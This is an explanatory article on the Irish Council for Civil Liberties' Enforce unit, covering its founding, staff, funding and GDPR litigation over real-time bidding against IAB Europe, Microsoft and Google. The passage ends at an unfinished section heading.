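# ICCL Enforce: the founding, staff and mandate of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' digital rights unit

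## What is Enforce, and when and why was it founded?

Enforce is the digital rights unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin. Its staff investigate how technology companies use personal data and algorithms, bring complaints and lawsuits under European digital law, and advise the legislators who write that law. They spend much of their effort pressing regulators they consider too slow. ICCL launched the unit in November 2023, after doing similar work under its own name for about three years.

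Enforce's parent body, ICCL, is much older. Kader Asmal, later a minister in Nelson Mandela's cabinet, announced its establishment on 30 June 1976, and Mary Robinson, later President of Ireland, was another founding member, according to ICCL's *Independent and fearless*. ICCL campaigns on policing, criminal justice, equality and the right to protest, mostly within Ireland. Enforce's work is mostly focused abroad because of how the EU divides responsibility for enforcing its data law.

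### Why Dublin matters

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. National regulators enforce it. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with its lead authority, the regulator in the country where it has its main EU establishment. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their EU base in Ireland, so their lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Amazon's is in Luxembourg.

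Lawyers call the arrangement the one-stop shop. It spares companies from answering to every national regulator separately, but a slow regulator in one country can delay cases for people in all the others. Johnny Ryan, now the director of Enforce, gave this as his reason for joining ICCL: "Failure to enforce the GDPR here puts all European citizens in jeopardy" (Law Society Gazette, *Tech sector 'global figure' joins ICCL*, 2020).

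A woman in Vienna who believes that Google has mishandled her data can complain to the Austrian regulator because she lives in Austria. She can also authorise a non-profit organisation to file the complaint for her. The Austrian regulator passes the case to the DPC, Google's lead authority, and remains her point of contact.

The DPC may then look for a settlement between her and the company before it investigates. It has some discretion over how thoroughly to investigate, since a regulator has to investigate a complaint only "to the extent appropriate". It then sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If the DPC accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft and the others have two more weeks to object. If it rejects one, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national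 regulators sit. The board normally rules by a two-thirds majority within one or two months, and the regulator responsible for the final decision must follow that ruling.

Google can appeal against a DPC decision in the Irish courts. The complainant can sue the DPC there if it fails to handle her complaint or gives her no news for three months. She can also bypass the regulators and sue Google in Austria. A national judge who is unsure what the GDPR means can ask the European Court of Justice, which interprets the law and sends the case back.

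Cases stall most easily during the investigation. The GDPR sets time limits for objections and for the board's vote, but for the draft decision it requires only that the lead authority act "without delay". Until a draft exists, the other regulators have nothing to object to. The three-month rule helps a complainant get news of her case, but not a decision. A narrow investigation also causes trouble later, because the other regulators will find it hard to add issues that the DPC did not examine. In late 2025 the EU adopted a further regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, but it applies only from 2027.

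Other regulators can sometimes act without the lead authority. In an emergency, a regulator can impose temporary measures in its own territory for up to three months. National regulators can also use the EU's separate rules on cookies, to which the one-stop shop does not apply. ICCL has warned the Irish government that other member states are bypassing Ireland to enforce the GDPR, and that this threatens the country's place in the digital economy. The DPC rejects much of ICCL's criticism of how it has used its position as regulator, but neither side doubts that the position is powerful.

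### Real-time bidding

Most of the lawsuits that Enforce took over from the earlier programme concern real-time bidding (RTB), the automated auction of advertising space on web pages and in apps.

Someone opens a news article about depression on her phone. While the page loads, software on the site sends a message called a bid request to an advertising exchange. The request can contain the address of the article, the make of the phone, her approximate location and a code that lets companies recognise her from earlier visits elsewhere. The exchange forwards it to many possible bidders, so even the companies that lose the auction receive her data. Each bidder looks up the code in its records, estimates what showing her an advertisement is worth, and may bid. The highest bidder's advertisement appears on the page. The whole process takes a fraction of a second.

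ICCL calls this the world's biggest data breach. No hacker has broken in, but ICCL bases the claim on the GDPR, which requires companies to protect personal data against unauthorised use. It argues that nobody can control what so many recipients do with a bid request once they have it. The industry relies on consent. IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, runs the framework behind many of the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking, and a record of each visitor's choice is sent with the bid request. ICCL considers this consent a false legal cover.

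In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with ICCL*, Ryan and his colleague Kris Shrishak valued the industry at more than $117 billion and estimated that it exposes people's data in Europe 376 times a day. The interviewer was one of ICCL's funders and the 376 figure is ICCL's own, so that figure is best read as a campaigner's estimate. The argument about control does not depend on it, because one bid request is enough to share the data with many recipients.

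### From a programme to a unit

Ryan joined ICCL from the browser company Brave in August 2020, as a senior fellow on what ICCL then called its information rights programme. A grant from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, made the appointment possible, as the Law Society Gazette reported at the time.

For the next three years, ICCL did this work under its own name. It campaigned for the European Commission to monitor more closely how Ireland applied the GDPR, including through a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The campaign ended in January 2023, when the Commission committed to monitoring large GDPR cases across the EU. ICCL's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) says the process took 16 months, so it must have begun around September 2021. In 2022, ICCL and its partners won a decision with EU-wide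 effect against the advertising industry's consent pop-ups. In May 2023, ICCL published a study of the GDPR's first five years, and in June it challenged the DPC in the Irish High Court over Google's RTB system.

The name Enforce came later. Liam Herrick, then ICCL's executive director, wrote in the 2023 annual report that "in November we launched Enforce, a new unit of ICCL". The chapter called "Digital Rights" in ICCL's *Annual Report 2022* was called "Enforce" a year later. Some accounts date Enforce to around 2021, when the earlier programme was well under way, but the named unit did not exist until November 2023.

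ICCL's own publications make it easy to credit Enforce with work that came before its launch. The Enforce chapter of the 2023 report covers the whole calendar year, including some ten months before the launch, so it presents the Commission's January undertaking and the June High Court case as the unit's work. ICCL's web page *Our work* also lists the January undertaking among Enforce's main results. ICCL presumably saw no need to separate the earlier work because the people were largely the same.

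Herrick explained the timing in the launch statement, carried in Irish Legal News' *New ICCL unit to take on Big Tech*. He said digital technology was becoming "a vital frontier for human rights" and that ICCL had spent several years building expertise and contacts. He also pointed to Ireland's unusual position in the digital world. When it opened, the unit inherited ongoing litigation in Ireland, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg. In the same month, ICCL published two investigations, one on Europe and one on the United States, into how real-time bidding (RTB) data about military personnel and political leaders reaches outsiders who could use it for blackmail or hacking.

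Enforce's name reflects the view that Europe already has much of the law it needs but lacks somebody to apply it. Ryan and Shrishak told the European AI & Society Fund that they had "little faith in self-regulation" and wanted law that is "properly conceived and robustly enforced". They complained that the Commission neither checked how member states applied EU law nor policed competition in the technology industry vigorously enough.

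### The mandate

ICCL set up the unit to "investigate, litigate and advocate" for human rights and to push technology "back towards democratic value by 2030". The launch statement gives no measure for that target, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell in 2030 whether Enforce had met it. The donor appeal in ICCL's *How you can help* is a little more specific and links the mission to protecting journalism, enacting "smart law" and curbing hatred online.

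Enforce is more specific about whom it will sue. Its page on its work names technology firms, "their standards bodies, and enforcers that fail to act against them". A standards body is an attractive defendant because it writes rules or technical formats that a whole industry uses. Suing the body that defines what goes into a bid request, or how a pop-up records consent, could change the practice everywhere at once, while suing one website that runs RTB auctions would at best change that website. The DPC is the obvious example of an enforcer, and suing it is attractive for a similar reason, since a court order that made a lead authority investigate a company would reach all of that company's users.

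Advising legislators has been part of Enforce's mandate from the start. In the launch statement, ICCL listed investigating industry practices first, then sharing technical expertise with legislators, and only then strategic litigation, which it would pursue "where necessary". During 2023 the staff worked on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, its rules on product liability and its proposals on health data, as well as on guidelines for elections in the African Union. Litigation supplements this lobbying. One practical reason to do both is that a parliament can pass a bill before a court rules, and Ryan and Shrishak said in their interview that Covid-19 had severely slowed Europe's courts.

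Enforce's remit also extends beyond large companies to the state. Its staff campaign against the use of facial recognition by the Garda Síochána, the Irish police. ICCL's *Media Centre* calls Enforce a "digital rights unit", which suits it better than the narrower "tech accountability unit" that Irish Legal News used in *Louise Hooper appointed AI expert by ICCL Enforce*.

### Legal status and money

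Enforce tells donors that it "is a unit of ICCL". It has no separate legal existence, so grants and contracts for Enforce belong to ICCL, and either ICCL or a named person must be the claimant in any lawsuit. ICCL is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for Irish non-profits, which has members but no shareholders.

Enforce's finances are also hard to separate from ICCL's. ICCL publishes its income by funder and its spending under two broad headings, campaigns and support costs, neither of which has a line for Enforce. The figures below, from the 2023 report and ICCL's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), are for the whole organisation.

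| Source of income | 2023 (€) | 2024 (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Society Foundations | 236,352 | 411,753 |
| The Rowan Trust | 168,897 | 201,291 |
| Luminate | 139,386 | 189,263 |
| Sigrid Rausing Trust | 68,210 | 171,364 |
| Limelight Foundation | none listed | 150,000 |
| International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations | 98,882 | 99,947 |
| European AI & Society Fund | 120,256 | 84,117 |
| Minderoo Foundation | 283,181 | none listed |
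| All other income | 165,247 | 175,691 |
| **Total income** | **1,280,411** | **1,483,426** |
| **Total spending** | **1,232,752** | **1,352,801** |

Some of these funders have an obvious interest in technology. Luminate, the European AI & Society Fund and the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights, together gave about €300,000 in 2024, a fifth of ICCL's income. That is only a rough guide to what Enforce costs, because ICCL may spend part of those grants on other work and may pay for some of Enforce out of general grants from foundations such as Open Society.

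ICCL describes itself as fully independent of government and big business. Its listed funders include no technology company in either year. Its chairperson, Colette Kelleher, wrote in the 2024 report that "we take no State funding". That is almost correct, but the accounts include €4,600 from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, a statutory body. They also include €34,398 from the European Commission, which ICCL has twice complained about to the Ombudsman.

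Foundations supply most of the rest. Enforce appeals to "donors of all sizes", but donations brought ICCL only €8,894 in 2024, well under one per cent of its income. This leaves ICCL vulnerable to the decisions of a few grant-makers. The Minderoo Foundation, its largest funder in 2023, is not on the list for 2024, but bigger grants from Open Society and the Sigrid Rausing Trust and new money from Limelight more than replaced its funding.

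## Who runs Enforce, and what did they bring to it?

Johnny Ryan directs Enforce. For most of its existence, his main colleague has been Kris Shrishak, a cryptographer who works on AI. Ryan spent years in the online advertising industry, which he now sues. That experience taught him how the industry works, but it also gave his opponents grounds to question his motives.

### A newspaper, an ad-blocking company and a browser

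Ryan started out in design, then moved into policy research at the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, which led to his first book. According to ICCL's *Dr Johnny Ryan*, the book was the most cited source in the impact assessment in which the European Commission decided against pursuing web censorship across the EU. His Cambridge doctorate was on the spread of militant memes. He was also chief innovation officer at The Irish Times, a Dublin newspaper. Publishers' interests have remained central to his case against tracking, but in his next two jobs he became known for his views on personal data.

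The first of these was at PageFair, where he was head of ecosystem. Ad blockers, which remove advertisements from web pages, were costing publishers money, and PageFair offered publishers research on the problem and a way round it. "We have the technology to put ads back," Ryan said in 2016 in DAC Group's *The Future of Ad Blocking with Dr. Johnny Ryan*, adding that PageFair also helped work out which kinds of advertisement to restore. He expected the system that had paid for web content for 20 years to collapse unless somebody found a legitimate and lasting way to advertise on the web.

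He found an answer in the GDPR. He told *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*, the IAPP's programme for privacy professionals, that he had "a huge smile" when he read it because it would reward companies that had respected people's data. He concluded that consent could not work in automated advertising without significant changes to the system. MarTech's *PageFair on IAB consent framework* reports that PageFair launched Perimeter, an advertising service in which publishers and advertising companies accepted limits on targeting so that they would not need consent.

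By the time Ryan returned to the IAPP's podcast in March 2018, he wanted online advertising to stop collecting personal data altogether. He warned that if companies did not change quickly, the economic damage would resemble that of the financial crisis a decade earlier. Most companies did not change, and no such crash followed.

Ryan moved to Brave in 2018 as chief policy and industry relations officer, reporting to its chief executive, Brendan Eich. Brave makes a web browser that blocks tracking, and the company made money from its own opt-in advertisements. Ryan testified before a US Senate committee in May 2019 on privacy and competition in online advertising. He also led Brave's campaign to have regulators enforce the GDPR, which included complaints about RTB.

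His stated aim was "to reform ad tech, not kill it", VideoWeek reported. The industry's rules, written by a trade body called the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), allowed a bid request to contain 595 kinds of data. He said new rules from Google and the IAB would meet his concerns. Under those new rules, the auctions would have continued with much less information about the person viewing the page.

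Ryan also argued that publishers would earn more without tracking. His main example was NPO, the Dutch national broadcaster, which removed outside advertising technology in January 2020 after years of discussions with him. In an August 2020 interview with AdExchanger, *Johnny Ryan Exits Brave With Plans To Push Hard For GDPR Enforcement*, he said that NPO's advertising revenue was up on the year before by 25% in July and 37% in the first days of August. NPO had also found new ways to match advertisements to the content of its pages, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from dropping tracking. A newspaper without a national broadcaster's audience might do worse.

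### The conflict-of-interest objection

IAB Europe attributed Ryan's complaints to his job at Brave. When he complained to the DPC that the trade body's own website forced visitors to accept tracking, IAB Europe replied that Brave blocked the advertisements publishers had chosen and "injects their own ads", which coerced publishers into giving up part of their revenue. It argued that Ryan therefore had an interest in presenting himself as an arbiter of privacy. Ryan answered in AdExchanger's *GDPR Complaint Calls Out IAB Europe For Illegal Cookie Wall* that Brave simply blocked all tracking. If a user switched on Brave's advertisements, the publisher received 70% of the revenue, the user 15% and Brave 15%. He said the publisher's share was far more than publishers usually got.

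IAB Europe (2019) repeated the charge in a press statement in August 2019, saying that Brave had a commercial interest in undermining its competitors' efforts to comply with the law.

Brave clearly had such an interest. Its browser competed with Google's, and its advertisements competed for the same budgets as other companies' advertisements. The Financial Times called it a "rival" of Google in a March 2020 headline about one of its complaints. Ryan's reply dealt with how Brave treated publishers, not with whether Brave would gain if regulators restricted RTB. Even on publishers the reply was incomplete, since 70% of a small sum can be less than a minor share of a large one. Brave's browser had also been found to be sending users to affiliate links, which typically earn a commission, without their knowledge. Ryan had to discuss this discovery in an interview with VideoWeek.

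In Ryan's defence, he had criticised IAB Europe's advice on consent in 2017, before Brave employed him, though PageFair also stood to gain if the industry gave up on consent. His later career is better evidence, because he left Brave in 2020 and has since pursued the same complaints for a non-profit whose listed funders include no technology company. Two of his partners in the original campaign, the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland and the Open Rights Group in Britain, were campaign groups that did not sell a browser. In any case, a complainant's motive does not determine whether a company has broken the law, and a regulator can test the evidence for itself.

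### From complaints to digital sovereignty

Ryan told AdExchanger that before joining Brave he had spent months trying and failing to persuade non-governmental organisations to act. He then spent two years at Brave trying to get regulators to act, and said that "nothing has been achieved yet". He described the British regulator as "particularly poor" and said the DPC had yet to produce anything. His next step was to prepare for litigation. He said that courts could be slow, but "at least you get a decision rather than a slow dribble ...", and that a regulator unwilling or unable to enforce the GDPR would also become a target.

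In the same week that he joined ICCL, Ryan became a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank that works on competition policy. The two posts are related because he sees unlawful data use as a source of market power. If a large company ignores the legal limits on its use of people's data, a smaller rival that obeys them cannot keep up. In 2020 and 2021 he wrote several articles on the overlap between privacy and competition law with the economist Cristina Caffarra and others. One urged the EU not to rush its review of Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers.

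By October 2025 he had extended the argument to Europe's relations with the United States. In *Europe Isn’t Weak*, an article for Tech Policy Press that month, he asked whether Europe would be "a bastion of democratic resilience or a vassal" and proposed that it regain control through politics, policing and procurement. Politically, he wanted it to copy Brazil, which had refused to give way to American tariffs and had passed a law to protect children online. He also wanted public bodies to buy European software. He complained that the European Commission still used Microsoft Office and had not even left X, while the Austrian army and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein were already moving to alternatives.

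The policing argument is closest to Enforce's work. Ryan called the GDPR Europe's "greatest weapon" against digital oligarchy and wrote that Ireland had done "almost nothing of substance" with it. He wanted the Commission to make Ireland enforce the law against the largest companies, arguing that European start-ups would never grow while foreign firms dominated the market through illegal data use. He judges regulators by whether companies change how they operate, so he is not impressed by fines that leave a business model unchanged.

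His economic claim is plausible but untested. American companies also have more capital and many more users, and the article includes no estimate of how much of their lead would disappear if Ireland enforced the GDPR strictly.

A month later Ryan returned to the subject with Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. *The EU has let US tech giants run riot* (Riekeles and Ryan, 2025) argued that the Commission's leaked plans to weaken the GDPR would hurt European innovators and benefit American firms. On 4 November Ryan (2026) posted that UN experts were in contact with the Irish government over its supervision of Big Tech.

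### Kris Shrishak

Before joining ICCL, Shrishak was a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, where he worked on applied cryptography, the security of internet infrastructure and privacy-enhancing technologies, which use data while revealing as little of it as possible. Some of these technologies allow calculations on encrypted data, so that several hospitals could count their patients with a rare disease without showing one another any records. Others let a person prove, for example, that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. According to his ICCL profile, Shrishak thinks these methods could be useful but that researchers have not studied their risks enough.

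He had probably joined ICCL by February 2022, when its list of his press appearances starts. That June he spoke at a conference as ICCL's technology fellow, according to GRC World Forums. He later became an Enforce senior fellow and led ICCL's work on the AI Act. He also worked on state surveillance. In 2022 and 2023 the Irish press quoted him on Chinese-made security cameras at public buildings, including the Irish parliament.

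Much of his writing is about what AI law should cover. In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and Risto Uuk argued in Euractiv that the EU's AI law would not be future-proof unless it regulated general-purpose AI systems. Such systems were soon at the centre of the debate, and the final Act has rules for them. In July 2022 he argued that the law should prevent serious AI incidents, not merely require companies to report them. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023, he looked to aviation for lessons on handling near misses, and in Euronews that year he warned against a return to self-regulation.

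More recently he has turned to how AI researchers think about human values. He is fifth of six authors on *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a paper about value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The team collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training language models, and kept the 94 that dealt mainly with value alignment. Two annotators read each paper and answered questions about it. In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82%, they treated people's preferences as a stand-in for values, typically by asking raters or other AI models which of two answers was better. In 91%, they did not say which group of people's values the system should follow.

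The choice of papers probably affected these results. The four starting papers rely heavily on learning from human preferences, so researchers who cite them are likely to use preferences too. The annotators also agreed less than the paper suggests. It reports average agreement of around 85%, but the figures in its own table average about 70%, and about 75% on whether a paper defined values. The 79% is therefore rough, though only a large error would overturn the finding that most of these papers leave values undefined.

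One passage draws on Shrishak's earlier work. It criticises the European Parliament for choosing Anthropic's AI models for its archives based on the company's claim that they were value-aligned, without an independent evaluation. In April 2025, ICCL had published a critique of the Parliament's use of generative AI.

### Who else works there, and who helps

As of late 2026, Ryan is the director of Enforce, an adjunct full professor at University College Dublin and still a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, according to digitalpolicy.ie's *Johnny Ryan*. Shrishak's position is less clear. He is an Enforce senior fellow according to Tech Policy Press' *Kris Shrishak*, but the value alignment paper, from August 2026, gives his affiliation as the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. He may have left ICCL or may hold both posts. If he has left, Enforce has lost its main specialist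 in AI.

The rest of the team is hard to identify. ICCL offers journalists only Ryan and Shrishak as Enforce spokespeople. ICCL's 2025 staff list groups them with Olga Cronin, its senior policy officer for surveillance and human rights, who spent 15 years as a newspaper reporter and sub-editor. Her title does not mention Enforce, so she is best described as an ICCL colleague whose subject overlaps with the unit's. Other staff, such as the policing and justice officer Emily Williams, are clearly outside it. Irish Legal News has reported that Enforce appointed Louise Hooper as an AI expert, but she is not on the 2025 list and may have joined later or work for it externally.

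That makes a core of two or three people, in an organisation that Boardmatch's *Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL)* lists as having 11 to 20 employees. Without help, a team of this size can study the technical rules of an advertising auction, write a complaint to a regulator, suggest changes to a bill and explain all this to journalists. None of these tasks requires a lawyer, although one would improve some of them.

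ICCL has told the public that it cannot give legal advice because it has no registered solicitor on staff, so Enforce needs outside lawyers for its lawsuits. Ryan had already divided the work this way at Brave. For the 2018 complaint to the British regulator, he wrote a technical report on how advertising companies used personal data, and the lawyer Ravi Naik wrote the legal submission, as the footnotes to a client alert by the law firm Lowenstein (2018) show.

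Partner organisations help Enforce work outside Ireland. A local group knows its own regulator and can put forward complainants who live in the country. Early in the campaign, in February 2019, the Panoptykon Foundation and the Open Rights Group joined Brave in giving the British regulator further evidence (McCarthy, 2019, *IAB denies any GDPR wrongdoing as complaints are filed with regulators*). Local knowledge also matters for procedure. In January 2021, a dispute over which language to use delayed the case against IAB Europe in Belgium.

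## How does Enforce use complaints, lawsuits and investigations against companies?

The case against IAB Europe took more than six years from the first complaints to a Brussels court's judgment, and both sides then said they had won. Ryan began the case at Brave and continued it at ICCL, so it was well advanced when ICCL launched Enforce.

### The complaints against IAB Europe

In September 2018 Ryan complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about real-time bidding, while Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and the academic Michael Veale made a similar complaint to the British regulator. Both relied on the GDPR's security requirement, as ICCL still does. Campaigners in other countries followed with their own complaints. The complaints about IAB Europe ended up with the Belgian Data Protection Authority because the trade body is based in Brussels. The complainants there included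 Ryan, the Panoptykon Foundation and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom.

The Belgian regulator concentrated on consent, a narrower subject than the auctions. Each bid request goes out with a TC String, a line of characters that records the visitor's choices. It might show that she lets one company build a profile of her but refuses another.

IAB Europe argued that these strings were not personal data. It also denied being a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data and is therefore responsible for that use. IAB Europe wrote the rules for the strings but did not hold the strings themselves. If either argument had succeeded, the regulator would have had little power over it.

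On 2 February 2022 the regulator rejected both arguments and found several breaches of the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to submit a compliance plan. All the other regulators concerned endorsed the decision, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*. ICCL announced that the pop-ups were illegal and that companies would have to delete the data they had collected through them. IAB Europe continued to deny that it was a controller, and correctly pointed out that the regulator had not banned the framework. The regulator's request for a compliance plan showed that it expected the framework to continue in some form.

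### The European Court of Justice

IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal. In an interim ruling in September 2022, the court found procedural faults in the regulator's decision, including a failure to explain properly why a TC String was personal data. It then asked the European Court of Justice whether the string was personal data and whether IAB Europe was a controller.

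The European court answered on 7 March 2024, in case C-604/22, that a TC String is personal data when companies can link it to an IP address or another identifier. Lewis Silkin's *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB* (2025) explains that this holds even if IAB Europe cannot make that link itself, because it can ask its members for the data needed to do so.

The court also held that IAB Europe shares responsibility for recording people's choices, because it sets the binding technical rules. IAB Europe is not responsible for what companies do afterwards, such as personalising advertisements, unless it also helps decide why and how they do it. Hogan Lovells' *IAB Europe and the allocation of liabilities for the TCF* treats this limit as a rejection of part of the Belgian decision, which had held IAB Europe responsible for more.

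In its judgment, the European court only interpreted the GDPR and left the Brussels court to decide whether IAB Europe had broken it. ICCL overstates the judgment by listing it as a victory in which the court found the industry body responsible for a "'consent' pop-up spam epidemic".

### Who won in Brussels?

The Market Court ruled on 14 May 2025. It agreed with the complainants on most points, but IAB Europe won an important one.

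| Point in dispute | The Market Court's ruling | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Is a TC String personal data? | Yes, if it allows identification | Complainants |
| Is IAB Europe jointly responsible for recording people's choices? | Yes | Complainants |
| Is it jointly responsible for what companies then do with the data? | No | IAB Europe |
| Did it break the GDPR? | Yes, the court confirmed the infringements | Complainants |
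| Did the regulator follow proper procedure? | Not entirely, but the court corrected the defects | IAB Europe |
| Should it pay the €250,000 fine? | Yes | Complainants |

IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the ruling the same day and said that the court had annulled the regulator's decision. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, disputed this in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*. They wrote that the court annulled only three points, two of which were procedural defects that it corrected itself.

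According to Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025), the court annulled the decision but replaced it with its own, which endorsed most of the regulator's findings and imposed the same fine. The annulment therefore did little to help IAB Europe in practice, since the court sided with the complainants on most of the substance.

The limit on IAB Europe's responsibility matters much more. If the court had held IAB Europe responsible for the auctions, campaigners could have challenged the whole industry's use of the data through one trade body in Brussels. Instead, they have to pursue the companies that run the auctions or take part in them.

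ICCL's press release, in a copy kept by the Nexa Center, said the court had ruled that the framework "is illegal", that it was live on 80% of the internet, and that the judgment applied immediately across Europe. DLA Piper's *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String* (2025) reports more cautiously that the court found the framework's use of the TC String does not fully comply with the GDPR. SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* makes clear that the court was judging version 2.0 of the framework, which IAB Europe had replaced in 2023. The court did not decide whether sending personal data to so many bidders is itself unlawful, which was the main point of the 2018 complaints.

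Meanwhile, Ryan had also challenged the auctions in Germany. In June 2021 he sued the IAB Tech Lab, which publishes the technical standard for bid requests, in a Hamburg court. This is presumably the German litigation that Enforce inherited in 2023. ICCL lists no judgment in the case on its page of the unit's main results.

### ICCL v Microsoft

In 2025 ICCL sued Microsoft, which runs such auctions. *ICCL v Microsoft* is Ireland's first representative action, a kind of lawsuit that the EU agreed in 2020 to introduce after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had settled with American customers for more than $9.5 billion, while Europeans had no comparable way to sue together (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ireland has had one Big Tech class action in five years*).

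Ireland passed its version of the law in 2023 and brought it into force on 30 April 2024. Only organisations approved by a government minister, called "qualified entities", can use it. ICCL became the first in June 2024. By June 2026 there were five, including the Austrian privacy group noyb and Digital Rights Ireland, according to Mondaq (2026).

A qualified entity can ask the High Court for redress, such as compensation, or for an injunction ordering a company to stop a practice. Consumers must sign up for a redress case before the court decides whether to admit it, but they don't have to sign up for an injunction. The entity must first try to resolve the matter with the company, but it does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss or that the company acted intentionally or negligently, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *First Representative Action Commenced and Progressing* explains.

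ICCL chose to seek an injunction, and wants the court to declare Microsoft's processing unlawful and order the company to stop or change it. Nobody will receive compensation from this case even if ICCL wins. However, people who sue later could use a finding against Microsoft as evidence, according to The Global Legal Post's *Collective redress in Ireland after the 2023 Act* (2026).

The court papers are not public, as A&L Goodbody's *ICCL launches action against Microsoft* notes, so outsiders know the claim mainly from press releases and hearings. The claim concerns Xandr, Microsoft's platform for selling advertising space through RTB. ICCL alleges that Microsoft builds detailed profiles of people who use its products and broadcasts intimate facts about them, such as their relationships and finances. The central allegation, according to Pinsent Masons' *First mass action under Ireland's Representative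 Actions Act*, is that Microsoft cannot monitor or control what happens to the data once it is broadcast. This repeats the security argument of 2018, but against a company that sends the data.

Ryan told the court that Microsoft's search and news advertising business had brought in $10.2 billion in the nine months to March 2025. Much of that money probably comes from search advertisements unrelated to Xandr, so the figure gives an idea of the company's size but not of what is at stake in the case.

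Microsoft maintains that its public documents sufficiently explain why its processing is lawful. Its lawyer told the High Court in June 2025 that ICCL should have sued Xandr instead, and that Microsoft had asked who was paying for the case. Ryan called the Xandr argument a delaying tactic and said the court could add or substitute a defendant later, as reported in The Irish Times' *Microsoft making billions from alleged unlawful processing of data for advertising* (2025). After an adjournment, the case went ahead against Microsoft as ICCL had first framed it.

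An Irish statute of 1634 forbids outsiders to fund a lawsuit unless they have a legitimate interest in it. No other EU country has this restriction. ICCL is paying for its case against Microsoft out of its general budget. The loser of an Irish lawsuit normally pays the winner's costs, and the 2023 law does not protect a qualified entity from those costs. Losing could therefore seriously harm an organisation of ICCL's size.

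Stanciuc, drawing on reporting by Politico, blames the funding ban for Ireland having had only one such case against a large technology company in five years. The ban must deter claims for compensation, which cost more to organise. But the five-year period is misleading, because nobody could bring a representative action in Ireland until April 2024. The Law Reform Commission, which advises the Irish government, was due to make recommendations on the ban after the summer of 2026.

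The High Court has put the case on its Commercial List, which handles large business disputes more quickly. A trial of preliminary issues was due to begin on 16 June 2026. Such a trial settles particular questions before the rest of the case is heard, and can narrow or end the claim. As of late 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether Microsoft broke the GDPR.

### The Hidden Security Crisis reports

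The Microsoft case followed Enforce's research into what RTB reveals about people, according to TechCentral.ie's *Irish Council for Civil Liberties takes landmark legal action against Microsoft* (2025). Enforce published its best-known work on the subject, *Europe's Hidden Security Crisis* and *America's Hidden Security Crisis*, in November 2023. Ryan wrote both reports with Wolfie Christl, an Austrian researcher who studies the trade in personal data.

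Ryan and Christl worked from tens of thousands of pages of industry material. Much of it described audience segments, which are groups of people that data companies label and offer to advertisers. A car maker, for example, might pay to reach people who seem likely to buy a car. Ryan and Christl looked for segments describing people in sensitive jobs and found some for military personnel and political decision-makers. They also looked for information that a blackmailer could use, such as signs of money trouble or poor mental health. They reported that Google and others sent RTB data to companies in Russia and China, where security agencies can demand access to it.

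The makers of Patternz, a surveillance tool that uses real-time bidding (RTB) data, said it could profile five billion people. That number comes from their sales material, so it may well be an exaggeration.

A segment's label proves only that a company offers a group of people under that name. Data companies often guess who belongs in a segment from the pages people visit, so a segment of soldiers may include many people who have never served. The documents also cannot show that a foreign intelligence agency has bought the data or that anyone has used it for blackmail. The reports are good evidence that a weakness exists, but they reveal little about how often anyone exploits it.

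In a study also published in November 2023, researchers at Duke University tested the danger more directly by buying information about US military personnel from American data brokers, in some cases for as little as 12 cents a record. However, the study dealt with data brokers in general and not with RTB in particular.

Google responded to Enforce's findings by saying that it restricts the data it shares in auctions more strictly than the rest of the industry, and that its policies prohibit such abuse. In January 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Google and another advertising company, PubMatic, had cut off a firm linked to Patternz. This suggests that Google's rules had not kept the firm out before then, although Google could cite the cutoff as proof that it enforces them.

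### The complaint about Google

When Ryan and Christl published their American report, no US law squarely addressed the security problem it described. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which forbids data brokers to supply sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Enforce could then argue that a data flow it had already described was illegal.

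On 16 January 2025, Enforce and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Google under the new law. They submitted evidence that Google's RTB system sends Americans' data to China. ICCL called their complaint the first under the law. A complaint to the FTC costs far less than a lawsuit. The agency can order a company to hand over records that Enforce has no power to demand, but it does not have to act on a complaint.

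Even if the FTC had wanted to act, it would have had to decide whether Google counts as a data broker. The law applies that term to companies that pass on data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. Google could argue that it collects much of its data directly from its users, but the complainants could answer that many bid requests come from other companies' websites and apps.

Enforce and EPIC also filed at a poor time, four days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency and replaced the FTC's chair. The agency does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint, and ICCL's results page lists it only as filed.

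### Was the research "decisive"?

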